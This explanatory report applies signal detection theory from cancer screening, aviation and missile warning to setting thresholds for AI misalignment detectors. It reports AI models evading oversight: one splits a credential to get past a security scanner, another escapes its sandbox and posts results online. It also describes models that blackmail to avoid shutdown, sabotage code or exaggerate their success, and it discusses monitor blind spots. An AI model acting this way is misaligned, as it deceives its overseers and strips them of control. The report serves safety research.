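# Setting and Handling AI Misalignment Alarms: Lessons from Medical Screening, Aviation and Missile Warning

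## How alarm thresholds work, and the systems compared

An artificial intelligence model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. The mildest cases are mundane. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a chatbot that misses the context of a question and tells someone to walk to a car wash. Its more worrying example is a model that lies to a user to serve some deeper goal.

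Companies that build the most capable models use detectors to look for misalignment. A detector is any method that scores a model or its behaviour for signs of misalignment. It raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen level, called the decision threshold. People must then decide whether to check again, stop the current task, hold back the model or halt its training. Some developers have promised in advance how they will respond.

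People working in cancer screening, aircraft collision avoidance and nuclear early warning have spent decades deciding how much evidence justifies an alarm, how to check one and who acts on it, and they have learned a good deal from their mistakes. AI developers face similar choices, but they can borrow from that experience only where the problems are alike. Comparing the fields requires a common vocabulary, most of which comes from signal detection theory.

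### Signal detection theory

The theory starts from the fact that evidence is usually ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes show pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor has to pick a cutoff, say 30, and treat every reading at or above it as positive. That cutoff will miss some diseased eyes and flag some healthy ones.

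Each such decision has four possible outcomes. In an example from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *ROC Analysis* (2005), a radiologist reads 100 mammograms, 10 of them from women with cancer. The radiologist flags 8 of the cancers and misses 2, then clears 72 of the 90 healthy women and raises false alarms for the other 18.

| | Cancer (10 women) | No cancer (90 women) |
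|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 true positives | 18 false positives |
| No alarm | 2 misses | 72 true negatives |

Two rates summarise the table. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off the alarm, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off, here 18 of 90, or 20%. Medical papers often report specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. Neither rate depends on how common cancer is, because sensitivity is calculated only from women who have cancer and the false-positive rate only from women who do not.

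The detection and false-alarm rates rise and fall together as the threshold moves. A stricter reader of the same mammograms might clear 85 of the healthy women but find fewer of the cancers. In an illustration by Swets and colleagues, a radiologist calls a woman back whenever the estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5%, which catches 80% of cancers and raises false alarms for 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those figures to 95% and 50%. That would mean finding 15 more cancers per 100 women with cancer and raising 30 more false alarms per 100 women without it. Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other, so improving both takes better evidence, with less overlap between the two humps.

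The ROC curve shows all of these trade-offs by plotting sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis at every possible threshold. A very strict threshold sits near the lower left corner, where the detector hardly ever raises an alarm, and a very lenient one sits near the upper right, where it nearly always does. A useless detector produces a straight diagonal between those corners, since it flags real and harmless cases equally often. The more accurate the detector, the further its curve bows towards the upper left.

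Analysts often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfection. If a radiologist compares two mammograms, one from a woman with cancer and one from a woman without, the area is the probability that the radiologist correctly identifies which woman has cancer.

The ROC curve matters because a single pair of detection and false-alarm rates cannot separate accuracy from readiness to raise an alarm. If scores for women with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width, the two recall policies above lie on almost the same curve, with an area of about 0.88. The difference in their rates would then come almost entirely from the threshold, not the readers' skill. Similarly, a developer that reports only the share of bad behaviour its AI monitor caught has given one of the two rates at one threshold, and could have reached that figure simply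 by flagging more.

Engineers developed these ideas for electronic signals. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out the theory in 1954, and the psychologist John Swets did much to extend it to the study of perception and then to diagnosis. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from wartime radar, whose operators had to tell bombers from friendly planes and noise. The theory also gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common real cases are and how much harm each kind of error does.

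### Bayes' rule

Someone who has just heard an alarm wants to know the probability that it is true, which is called the alarm's predictive value. Calculating it requires the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of real cases among everything tested.

Bayes' rule connects these quantities, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

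The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is for a real case than for a harmless one. For an alarm, it equals sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. The radiologist with the 100 mammograms has a ratio of 80% over 20%, or 4. Before the reading, the odds that a woman in the set has cancer are 10 to 90. An alarm multiplies those odds by 4, giving 40 to 90, or 8 to 18. These are the numbers of true and false alarms in the table, so the probability of cancer after an alarm is 8 in 26, or about 31%.

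The absence of an alarm is also evidence. A clear result is 20% probable for a woman with cancer and 80% probable for a woman without it, so its likelihood ratio is one quarter. It lowers the odds of cancer from 10:90 to 2:72. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, however sophisticated the test.

The rule also works on the raw score. In the glaucoma illustration, at a pressure of 30, the hump for diseased eyes is about twice as high as the one for healthy eyes, so a reading of exactly 30 doubles the odds of disease. A reading of 20 roughly halves them. These ratios are also the slopes of the ROC curve at the corresponding thresholds. A reading of 45 can come only from a diseased eye. A yes-or-no alarm at 30 treats 31 and 45 alike, which discards much of what the instrument measured.

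### Three older alarm systems

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. The radiologist looks for masses, sand-like grains of calcium and changes since the previous examination. Swets and colleagues note that roughly 20 variables may affect the judgement, including the woman's age and whether she has had a biopsy before. After an alarm, the woman has further tests before any treatment. These may be enlarged X-rays or an ultrasound, an earlier repeat examination, or a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a pathologist to examine. Breast cancers usually develop over months or years, so doctors can take days or weeks over these steps. A healthy woman who receives a false alarm goes through the distress and the further tests.

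Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which US regulators required after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. It is a last layer of protection, behind air route design and air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The equipment exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to find their distance and altitude, then projects the flight paths forward, assuming that no aircraft changes velocity. If the time to the closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set limits, it issues a warning. A traffic alert prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory gives them a vertical manoeuvre, such as a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute.

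All this mostly happens within the last minute before a possible collision. The TCAS calculation allows the pilot five seconds to react, which leaves almost no time to check whether the advisory is right. But an unnecessary climb or descent usually does little harm. The greater worry is that false and unnecessary warnings distract pilots and reduce their trust in the system.

Missile warning combines a short deadline with an irreversible response. American satellites detect the infrared glow of rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in flight. An alarm goes first to officers at a warning centre, who judge whether it is real. If they cannot dismiss it, they alert senior commanders and, in the gravest case, the president, who can order a counterattack before the first warhead lands. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia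 and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. Detection and assessment take up part of that time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Since no nuclear missile attack has ever happened, every alarm of one has been false, including the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported as a malfunction.

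### Detectors of misalignment in AI models

AI developers use several kinds of detector. Black-box methods rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning, while white-box methods inspect the activity inside it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, treats this as the main distinction between detectors.

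The simplest white-box detector is a probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it is doing. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, for instance honest and deceptive ones, and train a small classifier to tell the categories apart. The classifier is often just a weighted sum of the activations, and it outputs a score that can be compared directly with a threshold.

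*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer white-box method that uses two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the idea that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must carry much of its content. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was in a test, but its output did not mention this. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Someone also has to decide which descriptions are alarming, so the threshold depends partly on the reader's judgment,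 as it does in mammography.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions are black-box detectors. Current models commonly write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), watching that text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The monitor is typically another language model instructed to look for particular kinds of conduct.

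OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows why the company extended its monitoring from single actions to whole sessions. When a security scanner blocked a login credential, a model built to work for long periods split the credential into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so that the scanner never processed the whole credential. The model had written in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner, but each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's newer monitor follows the session live, can pause it and alerts the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

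Such a monitor has to keep up with the model it watches. In another of OpenAI's incidents, the model took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results on a public website. An hour is long compared with the time pilots have to respond to a cockpit alarm, but short if the alarm must wait for a human reviewer who is off duty.

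Monitoring also runs on a much larger scale than mammography. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported OpenAI's figures for an earlier system that checked the company's internal coding agent sessions after the fact. Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke one, and no real conversation reached the highest level. These alarm counts can't be used to calculate sensitivity or the false-positive rate, because both require knowing which unflagged sessions contained misalignment. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but employees notice only some of what goes wrong.

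Lindsey expects black-box monitoring to weaken as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Lindsey is right, the monitor's score distributions for aligned and misaligned behaviour would overlap more, and no choice of threshold could make up for that.

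Behavioural tests place a model in a staged situation that gives it a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, and record what it does. The score may be the share of trials in which the model breaks a rule. In one well-known test from 2025, models acting as agents in a fictional company would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds newer cases in which frontier models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Testers can run these scenarios before release and repeat them as often as they like, so their schedule is closer to a radiologist's than a pilot's. However, the tests measure conduct under deliberate pressure, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

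Developers rarely depend on one detector. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the assessment behind Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. That assessment drew on simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals, monitoring of early use inside and outside the company, and tests by outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) assigns safeguards by stage. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely once staff begin to use them, and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release. An alarm can therefore concern one session or the whole model, and the sensible response depends on which.

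### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated step if stated evidence appears. To be of much use, it has to specify what evidence counts, how strong that evidence must be, and what the developer will then do.

Anthropic made such a promise around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. It expected later models to come close to a threshold in its safety policy for the ability to do AI research autonomously, and it said it would write a sabotage risk report for each future frontier model. In a February 2026 statement, which appears in SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing*, the company described its report on Claude Opus 4.6 as fulfilling that promise. The previous autumn, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had produced *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which they describe as practice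 for obligations that might later arise under the company's policy.

The trigger in that promise is a capability and the promised step is a document, so neither involves an alarm from a misalignment detector. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks, also sets capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A very capable model can exceed such a threshold while doing just what its developers intend, and a weaker model can be misaligned without ever approaching it.

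Developers have nonetheless restricted models because of how they behaved. OpenAI suspended internal access to its long-running model, citing the incidents described above and mentioning no trigger set in advance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a pause of several weeks in the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which its unreleased models learn by trial and error. Most of that training has resumed with a new classifier monitoring it, but some environments remain closed until staff have reviewed them by hand. These responses disrupted the developers' work, but outsiders have little to check them against because they were decided after the event. The closest thing to a fixed rule is OpenAI's session monitor, which pauses a session when a sequence of actions is suspicious enough, though only a single piece of work is at stake.

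OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. An alarm-based promise lets work continue until evidence of danger appears, whereas this rule would stop work unless the developer could supply evidence of safety. A silent detector would therefore not be enough unless the developer could also show that it would have sounded if there had been danger.

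### A running example

Developers seldom have the numbers needed for calculations about thresholds, so this example uses an invented detector. A developer runs it once on each new version of a model, before release. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it raises an alarm for 90 of every 100 misaligned versions. Its false-positive rate is 5%, so it raises an alarm for 5 of every 100 harmless versions. The base rate is 2%, so 2 of every 100 versions tested are misaligned.

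The example treats every version as either harmless or misaligned seriously enough that the developer would want to restrict it. Real findings are less clear-cut. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, distinguishes dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, which the company did not find, from limited misalignment that depends on context, which it did. The example also assumes that the developer knows all three numbers exactly and that they stay the same from one version to the next. The invented detector has lower rates of both kinds of error than the radiologist with the 100 mammograms, but the cases it looks for are five times rarer.

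## Estimating how often an alarm will be right

Suppose the invented detector, which catches 90% of misaligned versions and clears 95% of harmless ones, raises an alarm on a new model version. That version is about 27% likely to be misaligned, though it is easy to mistake the detector's 90% catch rate for this probability.

Of 1,000 versions, 20 are misaligned, and the detector raises an alarm for 18 of them. The other 980 are harmless, and the detector raises an alarm for 5% of those, which is 49. So 18 of the 67 alarms are true. Harmless versions outnumber misaligned ones by 49 to 1, so even a 5% error rate on the harmless versions produces more alarms than the misaligned versions do.

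Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The odds of misalignment start at 2 to 98, and multiplying them by 18 gives 36 to 98, which is a probability of 27%. The alarm is informative, since it raises the probability of misalignment 13-fold, but the probability is still below half because it was only 2% before the test.

The same detector performs very differently at other base rates:

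| Base rate | True alarms per 10,000 versions | False alarms per 10,000 versions | Probability that an alarm is true | Probability of misalignment after a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 2.6% |

An alarm from this detector is more likely true than false only if more than about 1 version in 19 is misaligned.

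When real cases are rare, lowering the false-positive rate improves the predictive value far more than raising sensitivity does. At the 2% base rate, perfect sensitivity would raise the predictive value only from 27% to 29%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 79%. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built monitors for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing to cooperate. They concentrated on detection at low false-positive rates because they expect scheming to be rare, so even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm the people who check its alarms.

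Swets and colleagues describe an extreme case, a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered in the 1980s. It had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so its likelihood ratio was 19, almost the same as the invented detector's. By one estimate, it would have raised 5 million false alarms for every true one, which implies that about one bag in 95 million contained a bomb.

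*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from AI. A human expert, standing in for a misaligned model, carried out research projects honestly and then repeated most of them with deliberate flaws that changed the conclusion. For each audit, auditors had 90 minutes, AI assistance and the full record of one attempt. If a stated probability of sabotage of 50% or more counts as an alarm, the auditors raised alarms in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged work and 17 of 49 audits of honest work.

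In that experiment, 64% of the alarms were true, but sabotage was present in more than half the audits. If sabotage were present in 1% of research and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, only 1.6% of their alarms would be true. Their likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so an alarm would barely change anyone's estimate of whether sabotage was present. Shenoy and colleagues offer the 1% figure as an illustration, since auditors who expected less sabotage might also raise fewer alarms.

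### Whether people still respond

Pilots receive automatic warnings about nearby aircraft, the ground, engine failure and wind shear. Swets and colleagues report that these warnings were so often false that officials asked whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one warning in 20 was true. Buyers of cockpit systems nevertheless often demanded high sensitivity without mentioning the false-positive rate, and manufacturers complied. The invented detector would also be right in only one alarm in 20 if about 3 in 1,000 versions were misaligned.

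In a laboratory study, *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), participants worked on a tracking task while warnings appeared. Bonuses and penalties encouraged them to track accurately and respond quickly to the warnings. When most warnings were true, people responded quickly. When few were true, they mostly responded slowly. When the proportion of true warnings was middling to low, their responses split into a fast group and a slow group. These strategies were close to optimal given the payments. The slow responders were using their attention sensibly, so urging them to take every alarm seriously would probably not have helped much.

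The experiment therefore doesn't set a universal minimum, such as one in 20. The acceptable proportion depends on what people give up by responding and how much harm a late response does. Some evidence favours tolerating false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) found that an alerting system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task, while systems prone to misses appeared harmful. But at a 2% base rate the invented detector raises about 25 false alarms for every miss, which is well outside the range of that result.

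### How false alarms add up

A developer that releases models regularly will run its detector many times. Each harmless version has a 95% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, the chance that 20 harmless versions all pass is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer that had promised to pause after any alarm would probably have to pause at least once during those 20 versions, even though none of them was harmful.

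Using several detectors makes this worse. If five independent detectors each have a 5% false-positive rate, 23% of harmless versions will set off at least one of them. A developer with one detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per test to keep the chance of any false alarm over 20 versions to 10%. If the developer raised the threshold to reach that rate, the detector would miss more misaligned versions.

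False alarms on different versions are unlikely to be independent, however, because successive versions often share training data and methods, and one may be a further-trained copy of another. Suppose a harmless quirk triggers the detector, and either all 20 versions have the quirk or none do. In that extreme case, there is a 5% chance of 20 false alarms and a 95% chance of none. The average is still one false alarm per 20 versions, but the alarms arrive together, and staff could easily take them for mounting evidence of misalignment.

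### What counts as one case

A detector can test a single message, a whole task or a model version, and each choice gives different numbers. A 5% false-positive rate might be tolerable for a test that a developer runs a few times a year. The same rate applied to individual work sessions, on the scale of OpenAI's internal monitoring, would produce 500,000 false alarms for every ten million harmless sessions.

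The base rate also depends on whether the unit is a model version or a task. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a deceptive model that misbehaves so rarely that a search for bad behaviour would probably not distinguish it from a harmless one. Suppose that 2% of versions are misaligned, and that a misaligned version misbehaves on one task in 100,000. Across all versions, only one task in 5 million would then contain misbehaviour. Testers who watched a misaligned version perform 1,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of seeing any. A thousand clean tasks would therefore be weak evidence that a version is aligned, but one confirmed case of serious misbehaviour would be strong evidence that it is misaligned.

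Medicine has less trouble with this because patients are largely separate cases. Whether one woman has a tumour, or a harmless shadow on her mammogram, usually has little bearing on whether the next woman does. But copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. If a thousand copies doing similar work all set off a detector, the alarms may have a single cause, which could be a real tendency in the model or a quirk that the detector misreads. Multiplying the odds by 18 for each alarm would produce near-certainty from what may be one piece of evidence.

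The same problem affects studies of detectors. Shenoy and colleagues collected 104 audits, but these covered only 22 research records, all by one researcher, and two of the sabotaged records were almost identical. The area under the auditors' ROC curve was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77 that accounts for the same experiments and auditors appearing in more than one audit. A standard formula that treats all 104 audits as independent would give a narrower interval, roughly 0.48 to 0.70.

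Establishing a low false-positive rate also takes many cases. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 independent harmless cases with no false alarms. It can easily collect that many sessions, but no developer has 300 unrelated model versions. The false-positive rate of a version-level detector will remain a rough estimate for a long time, even if the developer somehow knows that all its past versions were harmless.

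### When nobody knows the base rate

Breast screening programmes can estimate their base rate from cancer registries, which record the cancers diagnosed in a population. The evidence behind these records is good by the standards of most fields. As Swets and colleagues explain, a pathologist's examination of tissue usually confirms the positive cases, and years without symptoms confirm most of the negative ones.

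There is no registry of serious misalignment, and no equivalent of a pathologist to confirm the cases that would go into one. The nearest substitutes are surveys of milder misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained severe attempts to weaken monitoring or review, and 1.8% contained severe exaggeration of success. In Transluce's own traffic, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two exaggeration rates, 0.1% and 1.8%, are close to the first two base rates in the table above, at which the same detector's alarms are true 1.8% and 27% of the time respectively. A developer that took its base rate from the wrong population could therefore badly misjudge how often its alarms will be right.

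Estimates like these also depend on the detector that produced them. Zhang used a language model as the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless sessions, the measured rate would be 1.9% even if no agent had misbehaved. Zhang refined the judge's instructions to avoid false positives among severe cases, which reduces this risk. But even a perfect survey of sessions would not measure what share of model versions have dangerous goals.

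A developer can still calculate with a range of assumed base rates. Suppose it would delay a release if the probability of misalignment reached 10%. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 18 is then enough to justify a delay whenever the base rate is above about 0.6%. Colleagues who put the base rate at 2% and at 20% can agree to delay without settling which figure is right. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would disagree, but everyone would know that the disagreement was about the base rate.

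Another approach is to cap the number of false alarms. If reviewers can investigate 50 false alarms a week and the detector checks 100,000 sessions in that time, the false-positive rate must be no higher than 0.05%. The developer can find the threshold that meets this limit by running the detector on harmless sessions, without knowing the base rate or having any examples of misalignment.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds in much the same way in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on a deliberately narrow set of examples, then tested the models on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including scheming, extreme flattery and hidden use of software tools. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard models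 caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding a second detector, which flags anything unlike the training data, raised that to 45%.

Developers can also publish likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. The ratios make it possible to compare detectors that different teams have tested on different mixtures of cases:

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability that an alarm is true at a 1% base rate |
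|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 90% | 5% | 18 | 15% |
| Human auditors (Shenoy and colleagues) | 55% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| Guard models (Feng and colleagues) | 39% | 1% | 39 | 28% |
| Guard models with added detector (Feng and colleagues) | 45% | 1% | 45 | 31% |

The guard models miss more than half of the failures, but their alarms are more likely to be right than the hypothetical detector's. This advantage may shrink in real use, because unusual but harmless conversations could trigger alarms more often than the ordinary ones used to set the 1% false-alarm rate.

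Sensitivity is the less certain of the two rates in the likelihood ratio. As *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* describes, developers have plenty of examples of aligned behaviour but very few of misalignment. If a detector caught 9 of 10 real cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. With a 5% false-positive rate, the likelihood ratio would be between 11 and 20. That uncertainty is modest compared with the 200-fold range of base rates in the first table.

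A more serious worry is that the test cases may not resemble real scheming. Storf and colleagues tested their monitors on 7,500 records of AI agents at work, half of which contained scheming. The researchers produced the scheming by secretly giving agents a malicious second task, and they kept only the attempts that succeeded. A model that schemes without being told to might leave different traces, in which case the measured likelihood ratio would be wrong by an unknown amount.

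For monitoring millions of sessions, a false-alarm budget seems the best place to start, because reviewers' time is limited whatever the base rate is. Such a budget does not measure how many real cases the monitor misses. For a rare decision about a whole model version, a range of priors is more useful, because staff have time to examine each alarm individually and need to know how seriously to take it.

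### What the area under the ROC curve hides

Performance at low false-positive rates is therefore especially important, but the area under the ROC curve, the most popular summary of the curve, barely reflects it. The area gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, so the part of the curve below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the total.

Consider two invented detectors, each with an area of 0.90. The scores of detector A follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Detector B recognises 80% of real cases with no false alarms at all and can only guess about the rest. This is how much each one catches:

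| False-positive rate | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 80% |
| 1% | 30% | 80% |
| 5% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 97% | 90% |

Detector A makes up the difference at thresholds that would flag half of all harmless cases. Those thresholds are unusable for monitoring rare misalignment.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain the statistician David Hand's deeper objection to the area under the curve. When a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the area is in effect an average of its errors over many thresholds, and the detector's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. The relative importance of misses and false alarms then depends on the detector rather than on the harm each error does.

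Flores and colleagues also surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that plain accuracy, the share of all cases a classifier gets right, was the most common measure at two of them. Accuracy is even less suitable for rare conditions. At the 2% base rate, the invented detector is right about 95% of the time, but one that never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time.

Measuring the area only at low false-positive rates is a partial remedy. Storf and colleagues use the region below 20%, which is an improvement, but most rates in that region would still produce too many false alarms for a busy monitor. It is more informative to report sensitivity at several fixed false-positive rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the curve on logarithmic scales so that the low rates are visible.

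These figures must be based on enough harmless cases. In the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra achieved an area of 0.74 against 0.59 for the human auditors, a gap that could be due to chance. The model wrote only 20 reports on honest research, so a single false alarm would have put its false-positive rate at 5%. So few reports cannot show how it would perform at a false-positive rate of 1%.

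## Choosing the threshold from the costs of each error

When the hypothetical detector raises an alarm, the model version is 27% likely to be misaligned. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much loss the response would cause if the version were harmless, and how much harm it would prevent if the version were misaligned. A developer can use these two quantities to work out how likely misalignment must be to justify a response, and then where to set the threshold.

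### The break-even probability and the optimal threshold

Let C be the extra cost of responding to a harmless version rather than leaving it alone. Let B be the benefit of responding to a misaligned version rather than missing it. If the probability of misalignment is P, the response does more good than harm on average when

P × B > (1 − P) × C

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

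P = C / (B + C)

Suppose that stopping a misaligned version before release gains 49 units on net, and that either an extra week of testing or scrapping the version would prevent the harm. If the version is not misaligned, the testing loses 1 unit and scrapping loses 49. Testing then breaks even when the probability of misalignment is 1/50, or 2%, and scrapping when it is 49/98, or 50%. A single alarm puts that probability at 27%, which justifies the testing but not the scrapping.

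Written in terms of odds, the same rule gives the strength of evidence that a response requires:

required likelihood ratio = odds against misalignment × C / B

At a base rate of 2%, the odds against misalignment are 49 to 1. The extra testing therefore requires a likelihood ratio of at least 1, and scrapping requires at least 49. The detector's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 18, which is enough to justify the extra testing but not scrapping. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived a fuller version of this formula. Swets and colleagues recommend it for diagnosis in general, but say few people know or use it.

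Setting the threshold itself takes one more step. The ratio of 18 is an average over every score that sets off the alarm, and some of those scores only just cross the line. If the scores of harmless and misaligned versions follow bell curves of equal width, a score exactly at the invented detector's threshold has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, which makes misalignment about 3% probable. The best threshold is the score whose own likelihood ratio equals the required one. On the ROC curve, it is the point where the slope equals that ratio. With a 2% base rate, the best thresholds for three different cost ratios are:

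| C : B | Break-even probability | Required likelihood ratio | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Probability that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 49 | 2% | 1 | 93% | 7.2% | 21% |
| 1 : 9 | 10% | 5.4 | 81% | 2.1% | 45% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 49 | 55% | 0.3% | 81% |

If the 1:49 ratio is right, a stricter threshold would be a mistake, even though only 21% of alarms are true. It would remove the weakest alarms, and even those are worth a week of testing.

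The base rate matters as much as the harm from each error. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives the example of a slow-growing cancer where early detection extends life by half a year and a false alarm shortens it by a twentieth of a year, because surgery is risky for these patients. An alarm therefore does more good than harm, on average, when the probability of cancer is above 9%. If 10% of those screened have the cancer, the best threshold catches 80% of cases and raises false alarms for 17% of healthy people. If only 1% have it, the best threshold for the same test catches 42% of cases and raises false alarms for 1% of healthy people.

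Kaivanto and Steel (2019) give a more extreme case in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*. They take a 1971 American estimate that a false alarm for tuberculosis does 1/400 as much harm as a correct diagnosis does good, and apply it to a fairly weak test. In the United States, where the disease was rare, the best threshold would catch 14% of cases. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where about 1 person in 115 had it, the best threshold would catch 96% of cases and give false alarms for 78% of healthy people. Similarly, a threshold copied from another company could be wrong for an AI developer whose models were more or less likely to be misaligned than that company's.

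B is easy to misjudge because it measures how much the response achieves, not how bad a miss is. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with 1991 estimates for childhood lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 and a detected one still cost $4,361, so detection saved only $1,798. A false alarm cost $105 more than a correct all-clear, which gives a break-even probability of 5.5%. If there had been no effective treatment, detection would have saved almost nothing, however much damage the lead did. Similarly, a developer that delays a misaligned model for a month and then releases it unchanged gains very little from the alarm.

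### How many women to recall

A breast screening programme's recall rate is the share of women it calls back for further tests. In 2000 the Dutch programme recalled 0.89% of women who had attended before, the lowest rate in the world, and its doctors worried that they were missing cancers.

Otten, Karssemeijer and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of recall rate on earlier screen detection of breast cancers*, estimated what a lower threshold would achieve. They gathered 495 sets of mammograms that the programme had originally cleared, 245 of them from women who later received a diagnosis of breast cancer. Fifteen radiologists read them without knowing the outcomes. From how many of the cancers these readers caught at different false-positive rates, Otten and colleagues calculated the effect of raising the recall rate:

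| Recall rate | Cancers detected per 1,000 women screened | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89% | 4.20 | |
| 2% | 4.52 | about 35 |
| 3% | 4.58 | about 170 |
| 4% | 4.63 | 200 |
| Each further point above 5% | about 0.03 more | about 330 |

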